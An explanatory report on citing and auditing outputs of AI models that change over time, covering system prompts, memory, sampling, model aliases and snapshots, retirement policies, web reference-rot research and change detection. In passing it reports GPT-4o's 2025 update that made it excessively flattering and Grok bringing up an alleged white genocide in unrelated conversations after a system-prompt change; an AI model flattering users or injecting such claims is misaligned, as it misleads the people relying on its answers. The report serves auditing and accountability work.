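# Citing and auditing the outputs of AI models that change over time

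## What has to be recorded when a model gives an answer

A large language model is a program that writes text by calculating what is likely to follow the text so far. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build chat products around these models, and researchers, reporters, lawyers and investors quote the answers and rely on them. The answers are awkward to use as sources because the same question can get a different answer a minute later, and the company can change or withdraw the model without the user noticing. Citing an output means telling readers exactly what a model produced and where they can check it. Auditing an output means examining how it was produced and whether people's claims about it are correct. Both tasks depend on records made when the model gave the answer.

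In an invented case, a journalist asks ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat product, on March 12, 2026 how long a landlord has to return a tenant's deposit. The answer is 30 days. The law in the journalist's state allows 21, so the journalist quotes the answer in an article about bad legal advice. On June 12 a reader types in the same question, word for word, gets 14 days, and concludes that the journalist made up the quotation.

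That is possible, but several ordinary causes could also explain the difference. They are easiest to see by tracing the steps from the question to the answer on the screen.

### How an answer is made

The journalist's question was only part of the input. A program called the scaffold combines the user's text with other material, sends it all to the model, runs tools such as a web search, and returns the output.

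The input usually begins with a system prompt, a set of instructions from the provider or developer that the user often cannot see. Anthropic puts one at the start of every conversation in its Claude apps and revises it from time to time, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*. For current models, the company publishes only one version, which applies to some chats with web search turned off, and does not publish the versions used with web search. These prompts also don't apply to the API, which programs use to access a model, so a developer who tries to reproduce a chat answer that way starts from a different input. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a dated log of changes to ChatGPT's models, has a January 2026 entry on a new system prompt meant to make one model more conversational. Changes to a system prompt can have much larger effects. In May 2025, one such change led Grok, xAI's chatbot,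 to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations, as Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan recount in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025).

Any earlier turns of the conversation that were sent to the model also have to be recorded. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* warns developers that the model has no knowledge of a message the scaffold leaves out, perhaps because a long conversation no longer fits. If the journalist had spent ten minutes on commercial leases before asking about deposits, that could have shaped the answer, and a screenshot of the last exchange would not show it.

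ChatGPT may also add personal context. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources. If the reader had once asked ChatGPT about a flat in a state where the limit is 14 days, that alone might explain the June answer. ChatGPT can show some of the sources it used below a response, but the list may be incomplete, and it isn't shown when the user shares the conversation through a link.

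When the product searches the web, text from the pages it finds joins the input, and memory can shape the search query. By June, a page behind the journalist's answer may have vanished (link rot) or changed its text (content drift). Saving the citations does not help much. In the API, OpenAI's *Create chat completion* specifies response fields for a cited page's title and address and for the citation's position in the answer, but none for a copy of the page.

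Software then splits the input into tokens, which in English range from a single character to a whole word. In OpenAI's example, "ChatGPT is great!" becomes six tokens: "Chat", "G", "PT", " is", " great" and "!". The model uses its weights, a large set of numbers produced by training, to calculate a probability for each token that could come next. A new model has new weights and sometimes a new way of splitting text. Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic launched in October 2026, splits the same text into more tokens than Claude Haiku 4.5 did, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*.

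The journalist and the reader almost certainly got their answers from different models. ChatGPT's default in mid-March was GPT-5.3 Instant, which OpenAI updated on March 16, four days after the journalist's question, to change the tone of its follow-ups. On May 5, OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default, describing its answers as more accurate and more concise in *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), and on May 28 it updated that model too. Paying users could keep GPT-5.3 Instant for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), so in June the answer also depended on the reader's subscription and settings. Providers also update models without telling users at the time.

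A developer has somewhat more control. A program sends its requests to an endpoint, meaning an address together with a model name. The name can identify a snapshot, which is a fixed version of a model, or it can be an alias, which the provider can point to a different snapshot at any time. For example, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias that can point to the snapshot "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929". Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that "claude-sonnet-4-6" is also a snapshot, although its name has no date. OpenAI's "chat-latest" is an alias. A program that used it in March and again in June would have moved to GPT-5.5 Instant without any change to its code, because OpenAI pointed the alias to that model in May, as Tarre reported in *OpenAI replaces ChatGPT default model with GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026).

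Even a snapshot does not fix the whole system. Anthropic keeps the weights behind a model name constant but may change the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them. It acknowledges that these changes occasionally produce small differences in behavior.

Sampling is the step that introduces chance. Suppose that after "The landlord has" the model gives " 30" a probability of 60 percent, " 14" 30 percent and " 21" 10 percent. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next token, until the answer is complete. With these probabilities, two people who sent identical input to an identical model would get different numbers 54 percent of the time.

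A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the odds before the draw. In effect the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

| Next token | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| " 30" | 78% | 60% | 47% |
| " 14" | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| " 21" | 2% | 10% | 19% |

Setting the temperature to 0 selects greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most probable token. Another setting, top-P, removes unlikely tokens from the draw. According to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, the software keeps tokens in order from most to least probable until their probabilities add up to the chosen value. With top-P at 0.9 and temperature at 1, " 30" and " 14" would stay in the draw, and the correct answer, " 21", could never appear.

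Developers can also send a seed, a number that is supposed to make the random draws the same each time. OpenAI promises only a "best effort" at this and returns a code, the system fingerprint, that is meant to reveal changes in the configuration behind the model. Microsoft cautions that responses can vary even when the seed and the fingerprint both match, and Cohere cautions that model updates may invalidate a seed. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers either, because the load on the server slightly alters the arithmetic. Some newer models do not let developers choose the temperature. Anthropic says that a request to Claude Haiku 5.5 that sets it can return an error.

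The filters and the interface act on the answer last. A filter can remove part of an answer or stop it. OpenAI's API then labels the response "content_filter", which distinguishes this case from an answer that ended naturally or reached a length limit. A chat window adds formatting, links and buttons. Any of these can change between March and June, so the model may have generated a sentence that is missing from the reader's screen.

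How much of this a person can write down depends on how they reached the model.

| Part of the process | What the journalist can save from ChatGPT | What a developer can save from the API |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | All turns, with the date and time | All messages, with an identifier and a time for each response |
| System prompt | OpenAI's is out of view; the journalist's own custom instructions | The developer's own instructions |
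| Memory and web pages | The sources on screen, perhaps incomplete, and copies of the pages | Material that the developer's program supplied; titles and addresses of cited pages |
| Model | The name in the menu | The model name in the request and in the response, and sometimes a fingerprint |
| Sampling | The thinking level, where the product offers one | Temperature, top-P and seed, where the model accepts them |
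| Filters | Any visible refusal or gap | The reason why the output ended |

The rest is in the provider's hands: the weights, the routing of a particular request, the state of the classifiers that day.

### Four questions about one answer

The reader's complaint conflates four questions that need different evidence: whether ChatGPT produced the words in the article, which system produced them, whether that system would produce them again, and whether the limit is 30 days.

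The evidence that ChatGPT produced the words in March is an output record, which consists of the saved output, the input, the model's identity, the settings and the time. A suspicious reader has no reason to accept the record if the journalist could have altered it unnoticed. The reader's own attempt in June is very weak evidence of what ChatGPT produced in March. Even if the March system were still running, an answer with a 10 percent chance of appearing would fail to appear in any of ten independent attempts about 35 percent of the time.

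The record can also identify the system, but "ChatGPT" is too broad a name to do so. "GPT-5.3 Instant" is more precise, and with the date it places the answer before the March 16 update. Even a specific name can cover more than one version. Later in 2026, OpenAI served one version of GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary chats and another in its Work and Codex products. A conversation can also change models partway through. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, it moved existing conversations to newer models, so a chat that the journalist had begun on GPT-5.1 in February would have continued on GPT-5.3 Instant the day after the switch. Paying users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking got answers from GPT-5.4 mini, which was not in the menu. The record should therefore name the model for each answer, rather than once at the top of the conversation.

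Even a complete record can't establish whether the system would give the same answer again. Someone has to repeat the question many times to measure how often the answer recurs. That requires access to the same system, which soon ends. OpenAI's three months of continued access to GPT-5.3 Instant ended in August. In November, less than five months after GPT-5.6 Sol reached ChatGPT, the company set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 (Blake, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, 2026). API snapshots also expire. Anthropic scheduled the snapshot behind "claude-sonnet-4-5" to retire on November 30, 2026, fourteen months after the date in the snapshot's name.

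The statute is the place to check the deposit limit, which is 21 days in the journalist's state. Even if the reader had also got 30 days, a hundred times in a row, that would only be evidence about the model, which can be consistently wrong. The journalist's quotation can also be accurate when the answer it quotes is false, and an article about bad legal advice quotes the answer because it is false.

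### Replay and rerun

People checking a claim about a model often say they will "reproduce" it, which can mean either a replay or a rerun. A replay repeats an analysis on stored outputs. A rerun sends the same input to a model again and collects new outputs.

Suppose the journalist had asked ChatGPT 200 housing questions in March and reported that 58 of the answers were wrong. A colleague with the saved answers and the statutes can repeat the count. If the colleague finds 49 errors, either the two judged some answers differently or one of them miscounted, and they can review the disputed answers together. If the reader instead reruns the 200 questions in June and finds 31 errors, that result describes ChatGPT in June and does not change the March figure. It also does not show why the number fell, since the model, the system prompt, the reader's memory settings, the web pages and chance may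 all have contributed. A careful rerun can control some of these factors. In ChatGPT, a user can open a temporary chat and choose "Unpersonalized", which excludes existing memories and custom instructions, although OpenAI reserves the right to use some safety-related context in rare, high-risk cases. A developer can specify a model snapshot and keep the instructions and settings the same.

A citation needs only enough information for a reader to see what the journalist saw: the exact question and answer, any relevant earlier turns, the product and the most specific model name available, the date and time, whether memory and web search were on, and a copy that others can consult.

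How much more an audit needs depends on the claim. To check the count of 58, an auditor needs all 200 answers, including any that the journalist threw away and asked for again, and the rule for calling an answer wrong. To find out why a system behaved as it did, the auditor needs material that users seldom have. For AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, Ezell and colleagues ask developers and the companies that deploy agents to keep activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools, and to give investigators access on request. In the Grok episode, for example, a record of every user question and reply from that day would have been enough to prove the strange behavior but not to find its cause, which was in the system prompt.

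Even full access to a model may not be enough to explain why its behavior changed. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering. OpenAI had the weights and knew what it had changed, but its explanation was still a hypothesis. It suggested that several changes that had each looked beneficial may together have caused the problem.

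## What research on dead and altered web links teaches

Scholars, judges and reporters have cited web pages since the 1990s, and the owner of a page can edit or delete it without telling anyone. Researchers have measured how often that happens and built tools to deal with it, and much of what they learned applies to model outputs.

Researchers use the term "reference rot" for both link rot, when a cited page disappears, and content drift, when its text changes. Drift is harder to notice because a reader who finds a working page has no reason to suspect that its text has changed.

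### How often cited pages die or change

Klein, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2014), in *Scholarly Context Not Found*, checked 1,059,742 references to web resources such as project sites, software pages and blogs. They drew these references from a set of over 3.5 million articles published between 1997 and 2012, taken from the preprint server arXiv, the publisher Elsevier and PubMed Central, an open archive of mostly biomedical papers. They excluded links to other journal articles, which publishers and specialized archives already look after.

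*The Trouble With Reference Rot* (infoDOCKET, 2015) reports that among web links in articles from 2012, 13 percent in arXiv papers and 22 percent in Elsevier papers were dead. A program tested the links by requesting every address and trying the failures again two weeks later.

A live link does not show what the author saw, so the team also searched six web archives for the capture of each page closest to the citing article's publication date. That date stood in for the day the author viewed the page, which nobody had recorded. The team treated a capture as representative of what the author had seen if it dated from within 14 days before or after publication. In the London School of Economics post *Reference rot in web based scholarly communication and link decoration*, the researchers conceded that they had chosen this window somewhat arbitrarily. About three quarters of the references had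 no representative capture.

Klein and colleagues counted an article as having reference rot if at least one of its web references was dead or lacked a representative capture. To estimate the total for all of science, technology and medicine, they applied the Elsevier sample's yearly rates to the estimated number of articles published worldwide. They used Elsevier because, of their three collections, its growth was closest to that of the whole field. For 2004, 8.9 percent of the Elsevier articles had reference rot, which gives about 61,000 of 684,000 articles worldwide. By 2012 the share was about one in five, and among articles that cited the open web it was seven in ten.

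The one-in-five figure mostly reflects how rarely anyone could check what a cited page had said. It is much weaker evidence of how often pages changed, because a page that was still online and unchanged counted as rot if no archive had captured it during those four weeks. Of the Elsevier articles from 2004, 3,326 had reference rot, and all but 46 of them had at least one reference without a timely capture.

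In *Scholarly Context Adrift*, Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2016) measured change directly, using the same million references. They searched 19 archives for the last capture of each page before the citing article was published and the first capture after. If both had the same text, the page very probably had that text on publication day too.

They compared the texts with four standard measures, each scaled from 0 to 100. Simhash turns short sequences of characters into a fingerprint with 64 positions and counts the positions where two fingerprints differ. Jaccard and Sørensen-Dice compare which characters occur in each text and ignore their order. Cosine similarity compares the important words. The researchers illustrated the differences by comparing "birds eat cats" with two other sentences:

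| Compared with "birds eat cats" | Simhash | Jaccard | Sørensen-Dice | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cats eat birds" | 67.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| "birds eat cake" | 73.4 | 90.9 | 95.2 | 50.3 |

Three of the four measures give a perfect score to a sentence with the opposite meaning. Jones and colleagues therefore accepted a pair of captures only if it scored 100 on all four. As a check, they tested 120,734 pairs that the original web servers had marked as unchanged, and 98.9 percent passed.

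The test left 313,591 references, about 30 percent of the total, for which the researchers could be confident of what the page had said. In August 2015 they compared the captures of those pages with the live versions. About 67,000 pages were gone. Of the 241,091 they could compare, 76 percent had changed.

Any difference in the text counted as a change, however, even a new menu item. With a looser cutoff of 80 on the average of the four measures, about 60 percent of the pages cited in 2012 by Elsevier and PubMed Central articles had stayed similar enough, as had about 70 percent of those cited in arXiv papers. These figures probably understate change, because the sample left out pages that changed between the two captures, and the remaining pages were probably more stable than average.

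People who read the pages find much less drift. In Columbia Journalism Review's *What the ephemerality of the Web means for your hyperlinks*, Bowers, Stanton and Zittrain examined links in New York Times articles from 1996 to mid-2019. Of the 2,283,445 links to other sites, 72 percent were deep links, which lead to a specific page rather than a home page. A quarter of the deep links were dead, including 6 percent of those from 2018 and 72 percent of those from 1998. Reviewers then read 4,500 pages that still worked and judged that 13 percent no longer contained the information the article had referred to. Together, these results suggest that roughly a third of the deep links no longer led to the information cited.

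Much of the gap between 76 and 13 percent comes from what each team counted as a change, although the samples differ too. Anyone who reports that a model's answer has changed also has to decide what counts as a change, because two answers can differ in every sentence and still give a landlord the same figure of 30 days.

Links in legal citations failed more often. Zittrain, Albert and Lessig (2014), in *Perma*, found that more than 70 percent of the web addresses in three Harvard law journals, and 50 percent of those in US Supreme Court opinions, no longer led to the cited material. A judge's reasons can depend on such a source. The Court has since begun trying to keep PDF copies of the web material its opinions cite, and lists them on a page called *Online Sources Cited in Opinions*.

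In *When Online Content Disappears* (2024), Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues at the Pew Research Center took a random sample of almost a million pages from across the web that had existed between 2013 and 2023. By October 2023, 25 percent were gone, including 38 percent of the pages from 2013. The team counted a page as gone only if the server returned one of nine definite error codes or no valid response, and did not check for changed content, so the true rate of reference rot is higher.

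The newest large measurement, the Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026), looked up all 5.4 million addresses that Pew had collected, including links from news sites, government sites and Wikipedia, in the Archive's Wayback Machine, the best-known public web archive. About 26 percent of the addresses were dead, including 16 percent that the Wayback Machine had captured and 10 percent that had vanished completely. Another 18 percent were still online but had no capture.

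The Internet Archive's result is encouraging, but it counted a page as rescued if it had any capture, from any date. Of the references that Jones and colleagues studied, only 14 percent had no capture, yet for 70 percent the researchers could not establish what the page had said when the article came out. The Archive has also imported recent data from Common Crawl, the collection from which Pew drew its sample of general web pages, so its near-perfect rescue rate for the latest years is partly an artifact of that overlap.

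Several of these datasets show that the loss starts early. *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (2024), by Old Dominion University's Web Science and Digital Libraries group, covers 27.3 million addresses from the Wayback Machine. Among the pages that had died, home pages had lasted a median of 8.8 years and deeper pages only 1.3 years. Chapekis and colleagues followed almost 5 million posts on Twitter, now X, and found 18 percent no longer visible within about three months. Half of those disappeared within six days. Newer citations are also at risk. *URL Extraction from Scholarly Documents* (2026) estimates that 0.8 to 1.2 million links to data and software in arXiv papers will probably die within three to five years, though this extrapolates from a small benchmark.

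### Keeping a copy that readers can find

Suppose ChatGPT's answer about the deposit had cited a page on a tenants' advice site. To protect that citation, the journalist would need to save the page, and readers would need a way to find the saved copy even if one of the services involved shut down.

The journalist should capture the page on the day they read it, because the site may correct it before the article appears. The Internet Archive's Save Page Now service makes a public capture on request. Perma.cc, which the Harvard Library Innovation Lab developed, does the same for citations. Zittrain and colleagues proposed it as a shared system in which authors and editors request the copies and libraries preserve them for the long term.

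If nobody made a capture on purpose, an archive may have made one by chance. The Memento protocol is a standard way to look for it. As Aturban, Klein and colleagues explain in *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*, Memento adds a line called Accept-Datetime to an ordinary web request, giving the date the reader wants. A reader of the article would send the address of the advice page with the date March 12, 2026. The archive returns its closest capture and gives the capture's actual date in a line called Memento-Datetime. The reader has to check that date, because the closest capture may be from May. A TimeMap lists every capture of the address, and a program called an aggregator can send the same request to many archives at once.

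Klein and colleagues object to replacing a page's original address with the address of an archived capture, because this only swaps one link-rot problem for another. If the archive closes, the new link stops working too, and the reader no longer has the original address, which they could use to find captures in other archives.

Their project's alternative, Robust Links, stores three things together: the original address, the address of the capture, and the date. The link still points to the original address, and two extra attributes in the page's code, "data-versionurl" and "data-versiondate", hold the capture's address and the date. If the advice page disappears, the reader can open the capture. If the capture disappears too, the reader can still make a Memento request, which needs only the original address and the date. A printed citation can give the same three items.

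Few authors seem to archive the pages they cite unless prompted, although most of the evidence is indirect. WebCite, an early service that let authors do this before citing a page, had little success. Klein and colleagues suspected that authors either did not know about reference rot or did not want an extra step. Jones and colleagues found representative archived copies for about 42 percent of the references in articles from 2004 but only about 30 percent in articles from 2012, even though archives had been collecting more aggressively.

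Archived links seem to be adopted more widely where an institution or a program handles the archiving. *Law Library of Congress Implements Solution for Link and Reference Rot* (2016) describes how that library began linking footnotes in its new legal research reports to archived copies. Software has repaired more than 30 million broken links on Wikipedia and related sites, by the Internet Archive's count. Klein and colleagues were testing an add-on for Zotero, a reference manager, that archives a page whenever the author bookmarks it. Such tools are more promising because they don't depend on authors remembering to protect links that still work.

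### What archives miss

An archived copy of a web page from the right day may still show a page that never existed. A browser typically makes about 76 requests to assemble the files that make up a page, and an archive often collects the text on one day and the images and style files on others. When someone opens the archived page, the archive combines the text with the copies of the other files closest to it in date. The date shown at the top applies only to the text. Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel (2014), in *A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence*, found parts from several years before or after the page around them.

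A later test, *Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented* (2015), found that at most 17.9 percent of archived pages were both complete and consistent in time. Missing or mismatched parts matter a great deal for a chart or a price that the page loads separately, though they may do no harm to a sentence quoted from the main text.

The same capture can also look different on different days. Aturban and colleagues opened 16,627 captures 39 times each over 442 days, and 88 percent of the captures differed at least once. Some causes are harmless, such as a banner the archive adds, but even these make it harder to show that nobody has altered or forged a capture.

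Other pages never reach an archive. The reasons the Internet Archive lists include login walls, paywalls, blocks against automated visitors and heavy dependence on scripts. Archived copies of personalized pages also differ from what a user saw, because the archive's crawler, the program that visits and copies pages, receives whatever the site sends to a crawler. The copy won't show the special price a shop offered one customer or the feed a social network arranged for one user.

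Some sites now block web archives, partly because of AI. In August 2025, Reddit said it would limit the Wayback Machine to archiving Reddit's home page, according to a report in The Verge that Simon Willison quoted on his weblog. The archive would lose access to discussion pages, comments and user profiles. Reddit said that AI companies had been taking its data from the archive. If a chatbot cites a Reddit thread, readers can no longer count on the Wayback Machine to have a copy, so the person quoting the chatbot has to save the thread.

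### Where the comparison with model outputs fails

Jones and colleagues could infer what a page had said from two matching captures because a page normally has one state at a time. A model draws its answers from a distribution, so it can answer the same question differently without having changed. In the earlier landlord example, two answers from an unchanged model would differ 54 percent of the time, and the two-capture test would falsely report drift each time.

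The test can also miss a real change. Suppose an update swapped the probabilities of 30 days (60 percent) and 14 days (30 percent), making 14 days the most likely answer. One answer from before the update and one from after would still match 37 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent if there had been no update. A single pair of answers therefore provides almost no evidence of a change, so an auditor needs many answers from each date.

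The second difference is that a model's answer has no public address. A Memento request works because a page's address means the same thing to everyone. ChatGPT's users all visit the same site, and thousands of programs send requests to the same endpoint, yet they get different answers. Nobody can ask an archive for a list of the answers that ChatGPT gave to the deposit question on March 12. A link to a shared conversation doesn't solve this, because it leads to a copy that someone chose to make and that the provider controls. A developer can request an older model by its snapshot name, which is a little like asking for a page as of a date, but this gives access only to the model, not to its past answers.

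Finally, users can't rely on outside archives to save their conversations with AI models. The Wayback Machine had captures of more than half of the dead pages Pew found, in most cases probably because it had saved them during routine crawling. But a crawler won't find a conversation unless the user publishes it, because it is behind a login and no public page links to it. If a journalist doesn't save an answer, the only copy is likely to be the provider's, and the journalist doesn't control how long the provider keeps it or who may see it.

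| Lesson from web links | Does it carry over? | What to do with a model output |
|---|---|---|
| Make the copy when citing, because many pages vanish early | Yes, with more force | Save the answer at once, since no public archive is likely to have it |
| A working address does not prove that the content is unchanged | Yes | Do not treat a working model name as proof that the model is unchanged |
| The measured rate of change depends on what counts as a change | Yes | Decide first whether the wording matters or only the substance |
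| A copy may lack parts of the original | Yes | Save earlier turns and cited pages too, and note what was out of view, such as the system prompt |
| The original address, the capture's address and the date belong together | In adapted form | Keep the product or endpoint, model name, full input, date and location of the saved answer together |
| Automatic saving works better than relying on authors | Probably | Have the program that calls the model save every record |
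| A reader can request a past state by address and date | Only in part | Name the snapshot where there is one, and expect it to retire |
| Two matching copies show what the source said between them | No | Collect many answers at each date |
| Public archives rescue some of what authors failed to save | No, except for published conversations | Keep a copy outside the provider's product |

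## Fixing the model version and noticing unannounced changes

Suppose the journalist's newspaper decides to put the same 200 housing questions to a model on the first of every month and report whether the advice is improving. ChatGPT is a poor tool for this, because OpenAI chooses the version. Through an API, the newspaper can fix the version itself:

1. Request a snapshot by its full name, and use an alias only for trying things out.
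2. Save the model name that comes back with each response, next to the name in the request. If the two differ, the provider has resolved an alias or redirected the request. If they match, the newspaper still knows only what the provider calls the model.
3. Look up the retirement date, and look again every month. A program can read it from the "shutdown_date" field in OpenAI's list of models, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* has a table of dates for Claude.
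4. Send a small, fixed set of test inputs on a schedule and compare the answers with earlier ones. Only this step can reveal a change that the provider has not announced.

The test inputs belong in the newspaper's own files. OpenAI stored reusable prompts and ran evaluations for developers, but scheduled both services to shut down on November 30, 2026.

A study that uses model aliases should record which versions they pointed to. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, noted that "deepseek-chat" pointed to DeepSeek-V4-Flash and "gemini-flash-latest" to Gemini 3.5 Flash throughout data collection in July 2026. Readers need this information because Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash on July 21.

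An alias can also refer to different models on different platforms at the same time. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, "opus" means Opus 5.5 on Google Cloud's Agent Platform and Opus 4.6 on Microsoft Foundry.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promise

The three companies' current documentation differs on what stays fixed and on how much warning developers get.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) |
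|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed names | Dated snapshots, such as "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14" | Every full model ID, with or without a date | "Stable" names, such as "gemini-3.6-flash" |
| Moving names | Names such as "chat-latest" | Short aliases for models older than Claude 4.6 | Names such as "gemini-flash-latest" |
| Minimum notice of retirement | 6 months; 3 for specialized variants; as little as 2 weeks for previews | 60 days | 2 weeks for previews; none stated for stable models |
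| Requests after retirement | Fail | Fail with a "not found" error | Sometimes go to a newer model |

Anthropic makes the clearest promise about identity, which is to release any change to a model's weights or configuration under a new ID. Its older aliases were less predictable, because in October 2025 Anthropic typically moved them to a new snapshot within a week of its release.

Google promises less. It says its stable models "usually don't change", and its "latest" names point to a new model with every release. Google emails developers two weeks before such a switch only if it is a breaking change, meaning one that could stop a program from working. Developers presumably would not get an email about a new model that runs without errors but gives worse legal advice.

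OpenAI promises the longest notice but has not always given it. On October 14, 2026, it announced that its remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots would shut down on January 14, 2027. That is three months' notice, but its policy promises at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. OpenAI gives no reason in its deprecation table. A developer started a thread on its community forum about the shutdown "without required notice".

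Anthropic guarantees only 60 days' notice before it retires a model, and it gave 61 days for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and exactly 60 for Claude Opus 4.5. But it also publishes the earliest possible retirement date for each active model, usually a year after release. Anthropic will not retire Claude Fable 5.2 before November 9, 2027, so a newspaper that started in January 2027 could plan on eleven monthly runs. These dates don't cover Amazon Bedrock or the version of Claude that Google manages on its own cloud, because Amazon and Google set their own schedules.

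A model can also become unavailable to new auditors while it is still running. On September 18, 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before. An auditor who had not done so may be unable to query Gemini 2.5 Pro to check a claim about it.

### What a ChatGPT user can find out

ChatGPT's menu and release notes give a model name and some dates, but not a snapshot that the user can request again. OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, with no change to the API at that time. The removal date also depended on the user's plan, since business and education customers kept GPT-4o inside custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3, according to OpenAI.

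Readers can sometimes use the API to check a quoted output later. The journalist quoted GPT-5.3 Instant in March, and its closest counterpart in the API was probably "gpt-5.3-chat-latest", which OpenAI kept running until August 10, 2026, according to its *Deprecations*. The skeptical reader could have tried that model in June. The result would have been suggestive at best, because OpenAI could point that name to an updated version and the API request would have lacked ChatGPT's system prompt and memory.

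Routing makes it harder to identify which model produced an answer. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model according to the question. The next month, OpenAI began testing a system that moved individual messages to a different model when a conversation turned sensitive or emotional. A user who had picked one model could therefore receive a single answer from another partway through a chat. Asking the chatbot which model it is is not a reliable check, because its answer is based on its training and instructions, which may not include information about the routing.

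### How a fixed version changes anyway

A dated model name can later point to a different model, as happened with an early Gemini 2.5 Pro preview. Google released "gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25" on April 4, 2025. On May 6 it released a newer preview, "05-06", and redirected the older name to it. On June 26 it redirected both names to the stable "gemini-2.5-pro". Google recorded each step in its public change log, but a program that used the original name kept receiving answers, with no error to alert its owner to the change.

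Google did this again in 2026. On February 26 it announced that it would shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview on March 9. That was eleven days' notice, though Google's stated minimum was two weeks. The name then pointed to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

In October, Google rerouted requests for stable models too. It had released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13 with an introductory price meant to last until December 31. On October 8, it deprecated the model and routed all requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The change log has no earlier notice. Google routed requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash on the same day, and on December 1 it announced more deprecations and "automatic routing for Argon", its newest model, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

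For anyone keeping records, a redirect is worse than an error. If the newspaper had chosen "gemini-3.7-flash", its September and October figures would describe one model and its November figure another, all under the same name. An error on November 1 would have made the problem obvious. On Google Cloud, a separate route to the same models, Google typically does return an error for a retired model.

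ChatGPT users, by contrast, never had a fixed version of GPT-4o. OpenAI released an update that made the model flattering on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it on April 28, but the menu showed "GPT-4o" throughout. OpenAI later acknowledged that the results of its routine tests and of a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release an update measured flattery. The newspaper's questions about deposits would probably have missed it too, because a regular check detects only changes in what it measures. People who rely on a model's tone therefore need to include it in their checks.

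The faults in Anthropic's service in August and September 2025 are more troubling for auditors, because they altered answers without any change to the model. In its September 2025 postmortem, the company described three overlapping bugs. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. Another corrupted the choice of tokens, so that Thai or Chinese characters occasionally appeared in English answers. The third, a fault in the software that prepares models to run on Google's chips, sometimes dropped the most probable token from consideration. At its peak, the routing bug affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests, and the problems went undetected for weeks, as Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) recount in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*.

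A partial fault like this is hard to find with a few requests. When it began, it affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests, so ten independent requests would have had an 8 percent chance of including a faulty one. At a fault rate of 16 percent, the chance would have been 83 percent. Real checks would have been less reliable than these figures suggest, because Anthropic's system tended to keep sending a user's requests to the same server, so one user could see no fault while another saw it constantly.

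### The dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers

In July 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They asked each version whether 500 numbers were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6 percent in March to 2.4 percent in June. Many readers took this as proof that OpenAI had made GPT-4 much worse.

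The researchers had released the questions and the models' answers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, noticed that all 500 numbers were prime. On such a test, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100 percent and one that always answers "composite" scores zero, although neither can tell primes from composites. After also trying composite numbers, Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the March version of GPT-4 had nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always "composite". The model's usual guess had changed, which looked like a collapse in ability because the test included only primes.

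They found a similar problem in the programming results. The share of GPT-4's code that ran directly had dropped from 52 to 10 percent, but the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, and the researchers' program tried to run those marks along with the code. The researchers had not checked whether the code itself was correct.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added composite numbers to their test and still reported a fall in accuracy, from 84 to 51 percent. They attributed it partly to the June version responding less well to instructions to reason step by step. The 84 percent score on a mix of primes and composites is hard to reconcile with a March model that always guessed "prime". So Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the original test could not support its main claim, but their view that both versions were equally bad at the task is less well supported.

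The two snapshots had different names and developers could choose between them, so the episode is not evidence of silent updates, though it is often cited as such. Releasing the outputs set a useful precedent because it let outsiders find the flaw within days. The outputs are now nearly all that is left, since OpenAI shut down the March snapshot on March 26, 2026 and scheduled the June one to be shut down on October 23.

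### Detecting a change from outside

The obvious way to monitor a model is to run the same test on it repeatedly, but the cost adds up. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Researchers have since found much cheaper ways to detect changes.

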